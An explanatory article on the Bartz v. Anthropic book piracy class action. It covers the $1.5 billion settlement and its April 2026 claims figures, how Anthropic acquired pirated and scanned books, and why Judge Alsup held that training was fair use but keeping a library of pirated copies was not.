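# The $1.5 billion Anthropic book piracy settlement and the authors who claimed a share

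## What is the Anthropic book settlement, and what did the April 2026 filing show?

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a class action in the federal court in San Francisco over books that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, downloaded from pirate libraries. These websites, sometimes called shadow libraries, offer copyrighted books without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. On 16 April 2026 lawyers for the book owners told the court how many of them had claimed a share. The next day, Reuters' *Thousands of authors seek share of Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026) reported that nearly 120,000 "authors and other copyright holders" had done so.

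The money attaches to books, so the count of books in the filing matters more than the count of claimants. The settlement covers a fixed list of 482,460 works, the Works List, and by mid-April at least one owner had filed a claim for 440,490 of them. That makes a claims rate of 91.3 per cent, a figure that MLex's *Bartz class reports 91 percent claim rate in US Anthropic settlement* (2026) carried on the day of the filing. Hershberger (2026), in *Nearly All Works Claimed in Anthropic Suit*, a report for the book-trade newsletter Publishers Lunch, gave the exact number behind the 120,000, which is 119,876 claims. (Hershberger dates the filing to the Friday, but MLex already had it on the Thursday.)

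The settlement drew attention outside the book trade because of its size and because it was the only one of its kind. According to Reuters, it was the largest ever in a US copyright case, and as of April 2026 Anthropic was the only major AI company to have settled a US class action by copyright holders over the use of their work in AI training.

Nobody had received any money at that point. A judge first had to hold a hearing on 14 May and decide whether the deal was fair to the people it would bind. The judge also had to rule on the objections and set the lawyers' fee, which comes out of the $1.5 billion before owners get their share. The court approved the deal on 20 July.

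Sorting the claims took the rest of the summer and much of the autumn. An author and a publisher often both have a stake in the same book, and they may disagree on how to divide its payment. According to *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a running guide from the Authors Guild, the US writers' organisation, the settlement's administrator sent every claimant a summary in September showing who else had claimed each title and what percentage they wanted. Co-claimants had 30 days to settle their differences, later extended to 60. A special master, a neutral person appointed by the court, decides the remaining disputes. On 29 October the Guild reported that the first payments would go out in the week of 23 November.

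### The parties

Thriller writer Andrea Bartz (*We Were Never Here*) and nonfiction writers Charles Graeber (*The Good Nurse*) and Kirk Wallace Johnson (*The Feather Thief*) brought the suit. Bartz and Johnson also appear in the court papers through their loan-out companies, Andrea Bartz, Inc. and MJ + KJ Inc. A loan-out company signs an author's contracts and receives the author's income. The formal class representatives are those two companies and Graeber.

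The defendant is Anthropic PBC, an AI developer based in San Francisco. It denied wrongdoing throughout and argued that downloading the books and using them afterwards was lawful. The settlement did not require it to give up that position.

No publisher was among the original plaintiffs, but the class includes publishers because it covers both legal and beneficial owners of book rights. When an author gives a publisher the exclusive right to publish a book in return for royalties, the publisher becomes the legal owner of that right, and the author, who still earns from it, becomes the beneficial owner. If the rights have reverted to the author, or the author self-published, there may be no publisher to share the payment with.

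Two law firms, Lieff Cabraser Heimann & Bernstein and Susman Godfrey, represent the class. A claims company, JND Legal Administration, finds owners, processes their forms and handles the payments.

### The ideas behind the case

Claude is a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Its developer trains it by running enormous quantities of writing through the model and gradually adjusting its internal numbers so that its predictions come closer to what the writers wrote. Books are attractive training material because they offer long stretches of edited prose on nearly every subject.

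Copyright gives the owner of a book the exclusive right to copy it, and to license or transfer that right. Downloading a book makes a copy. Copying without permission infringes the copyright unless an exception applies. The relevant exception here is fair use, a US rule that judges apply by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it.

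The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*, which the court approved for sending to owners, sets out the two possible outcomes of that judgment. If the copying was fair use, the copier owes nothing. If it was infringement, the owner can ask for statutory damages of $200 to $150,000 per work. The amount depends on, among other things, the harm done and whether the copier reasonably believed the use was fair or acted wilfully. The owner does not have to prove an actual loss, which helps authors because they could hardly say how much one pirated copy of a novel cost them in sales.

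Most authors could not afford to sue an AI company over a single book, but a class action lets a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. A judge must first certify the class by deciding that the claims are alike enough for one case and that the named plaintiffs can properly represent the rest. The result then binds every member who doesn't opt out, including people who have never heard of the case.

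An owner who leaves the settlement, or opts out, gives up any payment but keeps the right to sue Anthropic separately. In this settlement an opt-out removed the whole book, so if either the author or the publisher opted out, the other was excluded too.

Class members who disliked the deal could stay in the class and object by writing to the judge and arguing that the court should reject all or part of it. They could still file a claim, and if the judge approved the deal, it bound them like the other class members.

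An owner who ignored the settlement notice might still be paid if another owner of the same book filed a claim. If no owner responded, none of them would be paid, and they would all still lose the right to sue over the claims the settlement resolves. The April count showed 41,970 listed works with no claim. Except for the small number whose owners had opted out, approval would resolve the claims over those books with no payment to their owners. The unclaimed money increases the payments for claimed books, and none of it goes back to Anthropic.

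Unlike most settlements, a class settlement needs a judge's approval, because it settles the claims of people who took no part in the negotiations. Preliminary approval means that the deal looks good enough to put to the class, and it starts the period in which owners can claim, object or leave. Final approval comes after a public hearing and requires a finding that the settlement is "fair, reasonable, and adequate". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) made that finding and overruled all the objections.

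### Timeline

- August 2024: Bartz, Graeber and Johnson sue Anthropic.
- June 2025: Judge William Alsup rules that training AI models on the books was fair use, and lets the piracy claims go on towards trial.
- July 2025: Alsup certifies a class of owners for the piracy claims.
- September 2025: the $1.5 billion settlement goes before the court, after a term sheet signed in August.
- 25 September 2025: Alsup grants preliminary approval.
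- 9 February 2026: deadline for opting out and objecting.
- 30 March 2026: deadline for claims.
- 16 April 2026: the class's lawyers report claims for 91.3 per cent of the listed works.
- 14 May 2026: final approval hearing.
- 20 July 2026: final approval.
- Week of 23 November 2026: date set for the first payments.

Some of these dates changed, and older documents still give the earlier ones. An early version of the notice, for example, lists deadlines of 7 January for opting out and 23 March for claims.

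Alsup made the fair use ruling, certified the class and gave the settlement preliminary approval. The case then passed to Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the same court, who held the May hearing and signed the July order approving the settlement. That order quotes Alsup's earlier reasoning at many points. The court adds the judge's initials to the end of the case number, so the number ends in WHA on papers from Alsup's time and in AMO on later ones.

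### Two common misreadings

Anthropic is not paying because a court found AI training illegal, though headlines and news reports can easily give that impression. The opening sentence of the Reuters story describes the settlement as being over the unauthorised use of books in AI training, and Hershberger wrote of the company's "pirating of books to train their LLM". Both phrases describe the authors' complaint, not the court's decision.

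Alsup held in June 2025 that using the books to train AI models was fair use. The trial set for December 2025 would have been about Anthropic's downloading of books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). The Authors Guild writes that Alsup had already found the piracy was not fair use, while the notice sent to owners describes this as a question he left for trial. On either account, Anthropic's exposure to damages came from the piracy, and Alsup certified the class only for the piracy claims. The Guild concludes that the ruling on training therefore applies only to the three named plaintiffs and not to the other owners in the class.

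The parties settled before trial, so there was no verdict on the piracy either. Without a settlement, the owners might have lost on fair use and received nothing, and Anthropic might have faced a jury free to choose from a very wide range of damages.

In the settlement papers, Anthropic stated that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. The US District Court for the Northern District of California repeated the statement in its approval order. The statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the settlement was a payment for training. However, it is the company's own account, was not tested at trial, and does not cover models that Anthropic trained but never released.

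The other misreading is that the 120,000 claimants are all authors. Reuters wrote authors "and other copyright holders", but people tend to leave out the second half when they repeat the number. Claimants could be publishers, authors' companies, literary estates, trusts or academic institutions as well as writers. None of the April reports breaks the total down, so the number of individual authors is unknown.

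The phrase "120,000 claimants" is slightly imprecise, because the exact figure, 119,876, counts claims. One owner could claim many books on a form, and two owners of the same book could each file. The claims covered 440,490 works, so the average claim included at least 3.7 works, and more if co-owners filed separately for the same title. A claimant could also submit more than once. According to the approval order, the administrator had received two separate submissions from a class member named Houghton.

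At least one owner filed a claim for 91.3 per cent of the listed works. Because a single owner's claim is enough for a work to be counted, the figure does not mean that nine in ten authors asked for money. Each claimed work receives an equal amount, roughly $3,000 before costs and fees, regardless of how many owners it has.

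## Which books did Anthropic download, buy and scan, and what did it do with them?

Anthropic took books from three pirate collections between early 2021 and July 2022, and in 2024 it started buying print books and scanning them. Most of the detail comes from two rulings Alsup issued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the *Order on Fair Use* (23 June 2025) and the *Order on Class Certification* (17 July 2025). Alsup drew on the company's internal messages, planning documents and staff testimony, and quoted them freely.

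### The pirated books

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021. That month or the next, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a pirated collection of 196,640 books. Its maker had already extracted the text from each ebook and stored it with a filename, which usually identified the book, and little other information.

In June 2021, Mann copied at least five million books from LibGen. They were ordinary ebook files, in formats such as EPUB and PDF, and most still had their covers.

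The last source was PiLiMi, which supplied at least two million more in July 2022. PiLiMi was a copy of Z-Library, a site made by copying LibGen and adding to it, so Anthropic already had much of what PiLiMi offered. About a month before the download, Anthropic's engineers compared PiLiMi's seven million files with the five million they had from LibGen, and they later downloaded only what LibGen had not supplied. When Mann saw that PiLiMi was ready, he messaged colleagues "just in time!" and one of them replied "zlibrary my beloved".

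The three downloads add up to roughly 7.2 million copies, which Alsup gave as "over seven million". That is a count of files, and the number of different books is smaller. According to the fair use order, Anthropic held 22 pirated copies of just six books by the three named authors. Four of those were copies of Johnson's *The Feather Thief*: one from Books3, one from LibGen and two from PiLiMi, even though the engineers had tried to leave out what they already had. (Bartz's *We Were Never Here* is not on the court's list of pirated copies at all. Anthropic had it only as a scan of a print book.)

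Neither side worked out the full overlap. Anthropic's expert checked 82 popular titles and found 65, 70 and 78 of them in the three collections. The company assumed five million different works when it estimated its possible damages. The settlement's list is far shorter, at 482,460 works, because owners also had to meet conditions such as timely copyright registration.

### Torrents and catalogues

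Mann used BitTorrent to download LibGen, and Anthropic used it again for PiLiMi. BitTorrent splits files into small pieces, which the downloader's computer collects from many other users and puts back together. An ordinary download comes from one server, and the authorities were shutting down pirate libraries that worked that way. BitTorrent doesn't need a central server to hold the files.

BitTorrent programs normally upload the pieces of a file they already have while they download the rest. A group of music publishers relied on this when they sued Anthropic, Mann and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, in August 2026. Sony Music Publishing's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that Anthropic distributed the pirated books as well as copying them, that other users probably received each book thousands of times, and that Amodei personally authorised the downloads. The plaintiffs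 in *Bartz* sued only over copying, so Alsup made no finding on whether Anthropic had uploaded anything.

While the LibGen files were downloading, Mann also downloaded a catalogue of them, with one row per file and columns for the title, author, edition, publisher and year. He pointed his colleagues to two other columns, the ISBN (the publishing industry's standard book number) and the MD5 hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so an engineer can match files, or check that a download worked, without opening them. PiLiMi came with a similar catalogue.

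Anthropic had practical reasons to know which books it held. Its engineers wanted to remove duplicates, because a model trained on several copies of the same text tended to memorise it and perform less well. They also wanted to see whether some categories of book improved a model more than others. An Anthropic employee nevertheless swore that the company had never relied on the LibGen catalogue to identify specific books. This testimony mattered because the authors' lawyers proposed to use the same catalogue to prove what Anthropic had taken. Alsup was content to let a jury hear it and decide.

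### Why Anthropic used pirate libraries, and why it kept the files

Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have bought books in many places but "preferred to steal them" to avoid what Amodei called a "legal/practice/business slog". In the certification order, he added that Mann took Books3 to avoid the trouble of paying, hoping the books would be useful for training models or for something else.

The Amodei remark has become the best-known evidence of motive, but its date is unclear. Alsup used it to explain the 2021 downloads and cited the same exhibit for the instructions Anthropic gave in 2024 to the person it hired to buy books. The remark shows that the company saw licensing as a nuisance, although Amodei may have made it after the piracy began.

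An internal document said Anthropic became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". Alsup did not say when this happened, but the company has since given a date. PayAuthors' *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run* (2026), a news item from a site that follows AI copyright cases, summarises Anthropic's account of the files in an August 2026 court filing. According to the filing, Anthropic used them in research training runs from 2021 until late 2022. In October 2022 it stopped a run, removed the LibGen and PiLiMi books and started again, at a cost of about $5 million. The new run produced the model that became the first Claude. No court has tested this account, but it fits with the settlement's statement about commercial models and with an internal complaint, quoted in the certification order, that models took a "performance hit" once Anthropic stopped training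 on the pirated copies.

Anthropic stopped training on the files but didn't delete them. According to an internal document, the company planned to "store everything forever" and saw "no compelling reason to delete a book". Staff described books they no longer meant to train on as a "hard resource" that might have other uses later. By Alsup's account, the company never deleted any of its initial copies, including those it had never trained on.

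### Buying and scanning print books

The lost performance gave Anthropic a reason to find replacements. Amodei and the head of training discussed the "cost to buy all the books" in LibGen and how likely they were to find any given title for sale. In February 2024 the company hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and asked him to obtain "all the books in the world".

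That spring, Turvey sent "an email or two" to major publishers about licensing, then let the talks lapse. Alsup thought the talks might have led to a deal, since another large technology company soon reached one with a major publisher. Turvey's team then bought print books in bulk, often second-hand, from distributors and retailers.

Contractors then stripped off the bindings, cut the pages to size, scanned them and threw the paper away. Each book became a PDF with images of the pages and machine-readable, searchable text. Anthropic built its own catalogue for these books and tried not to buy the same one twice, but it did buy many that it had already pirated. The scans included all nine books that the three authors sued over.

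Anthropic called this Project Panama internally. The name became public in January 2026, after the court unsealed more of the case file. *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan* (Price, 2026) excerpts the Washington Post story that broke the news. The story quotes a planning document that describes an effort "to destructively scan all the books in the world". According to the document, the company wanted to keep the work secret. The Post reported that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books in about a year.

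*Project Panama*, a later article for Euronews (Saueurs, 2026), describes how Anthropic did the work. The company bought tens of thousands of books at a time from sellers including Better World Books and the British company World of Books. A hydraulic machine cut off the spines, and the paper went for recycling. A scanning contractor described the target as 500,000 to two million books in six months. (Saueurs dates the unsealing of the documents to late July 2026, six months too late.) According to the documents, executives hoped that books would teach Claude "how to write well" instead of picking up "low quality internet speak".

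Some people at Anthropic had misgivings about how the project would look, according to Literary Hub's *Anthropic didn't want us to know*, which also draws on the Post. But buying and scanning books was legally safer than downloading them, because the company had paid for every copy it scanned.

### One book's path into a model

The list below follows *The Feather Thief*, a true story about a theft from a natural history museum, because Anthropic had it from all three pirate collections and from a print copy. Alsup recorded that at least one book by each author went through every stage, but not which of Johnson's books the engineers picked for training. From the second copy onwards, the list therefore describes what happened to any book they picked.

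1. The library copy. Anthropic kept the file as it had downloaded or scanned it, in what staff called a "research library" or "generalized data area". *The Feather Thief* had at least five copies of this kind, four pirated and one scanned.
2. The training-set copy. Engineers looked through the library, sometimes opening individual books and sometimes using software to sort them by language, subject or how famous the author was. They copied the books they wanted into a "data mix", the collection of texts for training a particular model.
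3. The cleaned copy. Software removed headers, footers, page numbers and other repeated text. Anthropic could also drop duplicates and unwanted books at this stage.
4. The tokenised copy. A model works on numbers, so software split the text into short runs of characters, called tokens, and replaced each one with a number from a dictionary that Anthropic had made. It simplified some words on the way, for instance turning "studying" into "study". The training process then copied this version over and over.
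5. The copy inside the trained model. The authors argued that a finished model holds a compressed version of the books it trained on and could recite them almost word for word. Alsup took this "for granted" in order to decide the motion, which is different from finding it to be true.

Alsup treated copies 2 to 5 as part of training, which he ruled was fair use. He judged copy 1 separately, based on whether Anthropic had bought the book.

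Anthropic conceded that it had made so many training copies that even an estimate would be impractical. It did not train on everything it had collected. Engineers compared the results of training on different selections, which, according to the evidence, included at least two portions of LibGen and four of PiLiMi. How many of the seven million files were used is unknown. Anthropic had handed over a spreadsheet showing what went into various data mixes, but took it back in April 2025. The two sides were still arguing over it when Alsup ruled, and he held the missing information against Anthropic.

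The authors did not allege that any infringing copy of their work had reached a user of Claude. In the public version, other software checks what goes into the model and what comes out. To block existing text, a filter needs text to compare against. Alsup left aside any copies that Anthropic had made for this purpose, because neither side had raised them. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic confirmed in its August 2026 filing that it still uses text from LibGen in such a filter. This use is separate from the five copies described above.

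### What was proved and what was disputed

The parties never seriously disputed the main events. Alsup wrote that there was "no question" that Anthropic torrented five million files from LibGen, and both sides agreed on how it scanned the print books. Daniel Gilbert, who co-wrote *Hacking World of Warcraft*, opted out of the settlement and sued on his own. In its answer to his suit, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had downloaded books from LibGen and PiLiMi in 2021 and 2022.

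The two sides disputed Anthropic's purpose. The authors argued that Anthropic wanted a permanent library and that training was just one use for it, while Anthropic argued that training was the only use. Because Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, Alsup had to read doubtful evidence in the authors' favour, and he noted at the end of the fair use order that he had accepted their version of the facts about the pirated copies. Anthropic could have put its own version to a jury at trial.

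*Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the US Copyright Office's short summary of the ruling, uses "allegedly" when describing the permanent library, the copying during training and the copies inside the models. The word seems too cautious for the copying during training, since both sides agreed that Anthropic had copied books to train models, but it is fair for the other two.

In its answer to Gilbert, Anthropic still denied that it had ever created or intended to create a central library, and said it acquired the book for the "sole purpose" of training. Its own staff's words count against this, as does Alsup's observation that "hundreds of engineers" could access the files and did make copies for other uses. The company's new timeline also does little to support its claim. If it stopped training on these books in late 2022, it still had them when Alsup ruled more than two and a half years later. The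 output filter may explain why it kept the LibGen text, but that is a different purpose from training. Elsewhere in the same answer, Anthropic described the purpose more broadly, as "training, developing, or otherwise operating" its models.

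## Why did the judge excuse training on books but not keeping pirated copies?

The fair use ruling depended on what Anthropic wanted the books for. If the company had used them only for training, an excuse for the training might have covered the downloads as well. But Alsup concluded that Anthropic had also built a library, and he judged the library separately. In his order of 23 June 2025 for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he ruled that training on the books was fair use. He ruled that scanning the print books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, for a different reason, but that filling a permanent library with pirated copies was not fair use.

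Anthropic had asked for summary judgment on fair use alone, before Alsup decided whether the case could go ahead as a class action. Fair use is a defence, so Anthropic had to prove it. The authors did not ask for summary judgment, which later made it harder to say exactly what Alsup had decided about the piracy.

### The four factors

Section 107 of the US Copyright Act tells judges to consider four things.

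- The purpose and character of the use. Judges mainly ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character and does not simply replace the original. Making money from the copy counts against the copier, but less so when the use is highly transformative.
- The nature of the copyrighted work. Fiction gets more protection than factual writing, and unpublished work more than published work.
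- The amount and substantiality of the portion used. Judges ask whether the copier took more than was reasonable for its purpose.
- The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value. Judges look for sales that the copying takes from the owner, and they also ask what would happen if everybody copied in the same way.

A judge weighs the four fair use factors together, without a formula, in light of copyright's purpose of encouraging people to create new work.

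### One use or several?

Before deciding whether a use is fair, a judge has to identify the use. Alsup took his method from *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court case about a print of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol had based on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph. The Supreme Court looked at the foundation's licensing of the print to a magazine, not at how Warhol had made it decades earlier, and held that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. It also held that courts should consider what the copier did with the work rather than what the copier intended.

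Alsup agreed with the authors that Anthropic had used the books to build a library as well as for training. He drew on a 1990s case about scientists at the oil company Texaco who copied journal articles. Texaco had paid for the articles in its central library, but the copies that employees kept in their personal desk libraries infringed copyright. Copies they used in the laboratory might have been fair, but that would not have excused the desk copies.

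Anthropic kept books that it no longer meant to train on, which supported this reading. The decisive step in Alsup's reasoning was to treat keeping a library for any purpose that might come up as a use in itself. That use needed its own justification, and a later fair use of some of the books could not provide one.

Alsup excused the training copies without asking where the library copy had come from, so training on a pirated book was fair use even though downloading it was not. A later NPR story, WNYC's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, said that the court had allowed training "as long as the company pays for the books it uses". That confuses two separate holdings. Anthropic was liable for having the pirated file, and would have been equally liable if it had never trained on it.

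The table gives Alsup's reasons for each use.

| Factor | Copies made for training | Scans of purchased print books | Pirated copies kept in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favours fair use. Anthropic used the text to build a system that writes new text, which is far from the ordinary use of a book. | Favours fair use. A searchable file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned and then destroyed. | Against. Anthropic built a general-purpose library from copies it could have paid for. |
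| Nature of the work | Against. The books are expressive, and Anthropic chose them for their writing. | Slightly against, for the same reason. | Against, for the same reason. |
| Amount | Favours fair use. Anthropic copied whole books, but a model needs a vast amount of text and none of theirs reached the public. | Favours fair use. Keeping a book in a new format means copying all of it, and no extra copy remained. | Against. Anthropic had no right to hold any copy, and it took millions of whole books in case they proved useful. |
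| Market effect | Favours fair use. Users got no copies, and copyright does not protect authors from new competing works or entitle them to training fees. | Neutral. Anthropic may have bought fewer ebooks, but owners have no right to a second payment for a change of format. | Against. Each pirated copy took the place of one that Anthropic could have bought. |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

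### Why training was fair

Alsup called training on books transformative, "spectacularly so". The authors had compared it to teaching a person to read and write, and argued that they were entitled to refuse permission. Alsup drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison, reasoning that people may have to pay to get a book, but they don't pay the author again each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing.

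The authors also argued that Anthropic had wanted the creative part of their work, and Alsup agreed. An internal document praised "good writing" that an editor would approve of. But he wrote that Claude had picked up grammar, composition and style distilled from thousands of works. Copyright protects an author's particular expression, not methods, concepts or principles.

The authors' best precedent was *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which a federal judge in Delaware had rejected a fair use defence for an AI legal research tool. Alsup distinguished the case because the Ross tool found existing court opinions, as the product it had copied from did, and wrote nothing new.

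Alsup thought the authors had a stronger point about necessity. They argued that Anthropic could have trained its models on other books or on none, for example by hiring writers to produce good examples or spending more on computing. Alsup assumed this was true, but the legal test is whether copying was reasonably necessary, not strictly necessary. Both sides agreed that a model needs billions of words. Even with books as a small part of the mix, that meant hundreds of thousands of them, so using any one book was about as reasonable as using the next. An awkward consequence of this argument is that the more books a developer copies, the harder it becomes for any single author to say that theirs was not needed.

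Much of this rested on the fact that the authors did not claim Claude had given users infringing text. Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case* quoted Alsup's statement that the authors were challenging "only the inputs, not the outputs". He relied on this point when he considered the purpose of the use, the amount copied and the effect on the market. He ruled for Anthropic on training even while assuming that the models had memorised the books, and he compared the software that filters Claude's output to Google's limits on how much of a book its search tool would show. The ruling therefore does not cover a chatbot that recites books, and Alsup wrote that the authors would have had a different case if infringing text had reached users, which they remained free to bring.

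### Competition from machine-written books

The authors told Alsup that training would produce an explosion of works competing with their own. He assumed they were right but said it made no difference, because teaching schoolchildren to write well would also produce competing works, and the Copyright Act does not protect authors from competition.

Judge Vince Chhabria, also of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, rejected that comparison two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. Chhabria ruled for Meta and agreed that training is highly transformative. But he wrote that Alsup had used an "inapt analogy" to dismiss the most important of the four factors. Chhabria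 said that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing books in a fraction of the usual time.

Chhabria called this harm market dilution. Someone who buys a machine-written romance novel instead of a human-written one has substituted one for the other, even if the machine-written novel copies nothing from the human-written one. He expected readers to keep buying established writers such as Agatha Christie, but thought new writers of her kind might never get noticed. He also thought gardening guides and news articles were more exposed than novels or memoirs.

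He also said a court would have to compare a world in which developers train their models on copyrighted books with one in which they train them only on other text. An author therefore has to show both that AI-written books are taking sales and that training on copyrighted books made the AI better at writing books.

The authors suing Meta had shown neither. They left dilution out of their complaint and their own motion, and offered little evidence beyond reports of AI-written books filling up Amazon. Chhabria listed what he still didn't know: whether Llama could write such books, whether they competed with the plaintiffs' books, how many sales they took, and how much the copyrighted training material contributed. Meta's expert had found no visible effect on the plaintiffs' sales in the period shortly after Llama 3's release.

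The plaintiffs failed to prove the one kind of harm that Chhabria thought could win, and he rejected their main argument as a matter of law. The Authors Guild (2025) was therefore too generous to them when it described Meta's win as "only on technical grounds". Their main argument was that Meta's copying had cost them the fees that AI companies might otherwise pay to train on their books. Both judges ruled that such fees do not count. Chhabria explained that counting them would be circular, because anyone who copies without paying has deprived the owner of a possible fee, so the owner would win on this factor every time.

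The two judges, Alsup and Chhabria, disagreed about market dilution more on the law than on the facts. Alsup assumed there would be a flood of competing books and still ruled for Anthropic. An author who could prove this before Chhabria might well have won.

Both judges addressed *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 appeals court decision. Accolade had copied Sega's code to learn how to make games that ran on Sega's console, and the court allowed it even though the new games competed with Sega's. Alsup cited the case to show that copyright tolerates competition. Chhabria answered that Accolade had copied the code only to reach its functional parts, while a language model writes better because it has learned from authors' expression. Alsup's own account of the evidence fits that distinction fairly well, since he accepted that Anthropic valued the books for their writing.

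The US Copyright Office took up the same questions in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released on 9 May 2025, six weeks before either ruling. It said that training a model on a large and varied collection will often be transformative, but that this is a matter of degree. The Office considered training for research, or for a closed task such as content moderation, the most transformative, and training on a cartoon series so that the model can draw its characters hardly transformative at all. Many uses fall in between, including training a model to produce new works for the same audience as the works it learned from.

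The Office also rejected the comparison with human learning. It reasoned that a student can't copy every book in a library for free just because the purpose is education. People remember what they read imperfectly, whereas training makes exact copies and produces a system that can write faster than any person can. On dilution, the Office admitted it was in "uncharted territory" but noted that the statute refers to the "effect" on the market without limiting the kind of effect. Thousands of AI-written romance novels would probably reduce sales of human-written ones.

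The Office took a different view of licensing from the one both judges later took. It had evidence of deals to license news, stock images and academic books for training, and it concluded that copying without a licence should weigh against fair use where licences are available. But it doubted that such markets would develop for every kind of work.

The report's standing is uncertain. The Copyright Office issued it as a "pre-publication version" less than 24 hours before its head, Shira Perlmutter, was dismissed, according to the law firm Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*. In July 2025, HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* noted that the Office had still not issued a final version. Judges can consider the Office's views but don't have to follow them. Manatt expected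 the report to carry some persuasive weight in court.

*Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*, the Authors Guild's response to Alsup's order, makes several similar points. It argues that he let his finding that training was transformative settle the other factors, although the Supreme Court had warned against doing so in the Warhol case. This criticism has some force, because Alsup's reasoning on both the amount copied and the market relies heavily on how different training is from reading.

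The Guild's complaint about timing is weaker. It wrote that Alsup insisted on ruling before the two sides had finished gathering evidence, especially on harm to authors. But according to the order, Anthropic asked for an early ruling and Alsup allowed it. More evidence of competing books would not have changed his answer either, because he had already assumed that such books would appear.

Reactions from authors' groups varied. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) called Alsup's analysis "thoughtful and well-reasoned".

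### Why scanning purchased books was fair

Anthropic wanted Alsup to excuse its scans of print books as a step towards training. He excused them for a narrower reason instead. Anthropic had bought each book and was entitled to keep it, and it replaced the paper copy with a searchable digital one that took up less space. Because it destroyed the original and did not share the file outside the company, the number of copies stayed the same.

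Alsup found support in older cases. In the Texaco litigation, the trial judge had suggested that copying a purchased article onto microfilm to save space might be transformative. The Supreme Court had allowed people to record television programmes at home to watch later. He contrasted these cases with that of Napster, the music-sharing service, whose users had also claimed to be converting songs they owned to another format but had shared millions of copies with strangers.

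The authors pointed out that they might have charged Anthropic more for a digital copy than for a print one. Alsup assumed they could have, but replied that copyright doesn't give owners a right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book.

The Guild also objected to this part of the order. Publishers sell print, ebook and audio rights separately, and the Guild cited two appeals court decisions, *Capitol Records v. ReDigi* and *Hachette v. Internet Archive*, for the rule that changing a work's format is not transformative. The Copyright Office's report states much the same rule. Neither decision fits Anthropic's scans very closely, because both defendants passed copies on to other people. ReDigi ran a marketplace for second-hand music files, and the Internet Archive let the public download scanned books. In a passage the Copyright Office quotes, the ReDigi court noted that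 the service did not deliver music in a more convenient form to someone already entitled to it. Anthropic was already entitled to its print books, so an appeals court could have ruled either way. Alsup's reasoning would not help a company that kept the paper copy as well or gave others access to the scan.

### Why the pirated library was not fair

Anthropic mainly argued that it had downloaded the books for a highly transformative purpose, and that this purpose justified every copy along the way. After the ruling, the company repeated that it had acquired the books "for one purpose only — building large language models", as PPC Land's *Court finds fair use in AI training but rejects piracy defense* reports.

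The argument had some precedent. In *Sega*, and in a later case about software that let people play Sony PlayStation games on a computer, the appeals court had excused copies that a company made while developing a new product. Alsup replied that those companies had bought their first copy, then made the further copies they needed for a single purpose. Neither decision treated the first copy as just another step in developing the product.

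The judge distinguished the search engine cases in a similar way. Google had scanned books that libraries already lawfully owned. In another case, a search engine had copied images from the web, immediately shrunk them to thumbnails and deleted the full-size copies. Anthropic started without any lawful copy and deleted nothing.

Anthropic's lawyer had also weakened the company's position at the hearing by telling Alsup that "you can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and then take any textbook you want, because that would destroy academic publishing. Alsup quoted the remark in his order and said it described the basic problem. The company also accepted that fair use would not protect somebody who kept pirated copies for purposes beyond the fair one.

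Anthropic also argued, more persuasively, that it could have borrowed the books from a library, as Google had, or bought them second-hand, as it later did. Alsup answered that Anthropic had done neither and had stolen the books instead. This doesn't quite address the economic point, since the authors would have received nothing from a library loan or a second-hand sale. His discussion of the market gives a better answer. The test is what would happen if the law allowed everyone to do the same, and the publishing market would collapse if anyone with a vaguely transformative plan could take books for free. Buying second-hand is different because someone had to buy each copy new first.

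Alsup looked at what Anthropic did with the pirated copies. It put them in a library in place of copies it could have bought. He said he was not punishing the company for bad faith, and its state of mind would matter only later, if a jury had to decide whether the infringement was wilful. Buying a print copy afterwards did not undo the theft, although it might reduce the damages.

### What the order left open

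Alsup wrote that pirating a book that is available to buy is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the copier uses it at once for a transformative purpose and discards it. But he said he didn't need to decide the case on that rule, because Anthropic had kept its copies. The Guild's response quotes the phrase as one of the court's findings, but it is better read as a strong hint about how Alsup would have ruled if a developer had trained on pirated books straight away and then deleted them.

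The judge also set aside works that nobody can buy or borrow. In a footnote, he noted that training does not require a permanent library, but a plagiarism checker might. Anthropic's output filter is arguably closer to a plagiarism checker than to training, but he did not rule on the filter.

The judge did not rule on copies that engineers had made from the library for purposes other than training, because there was too little evidence. He blamed Anthropic for that, writing that it had "dodged discovery".

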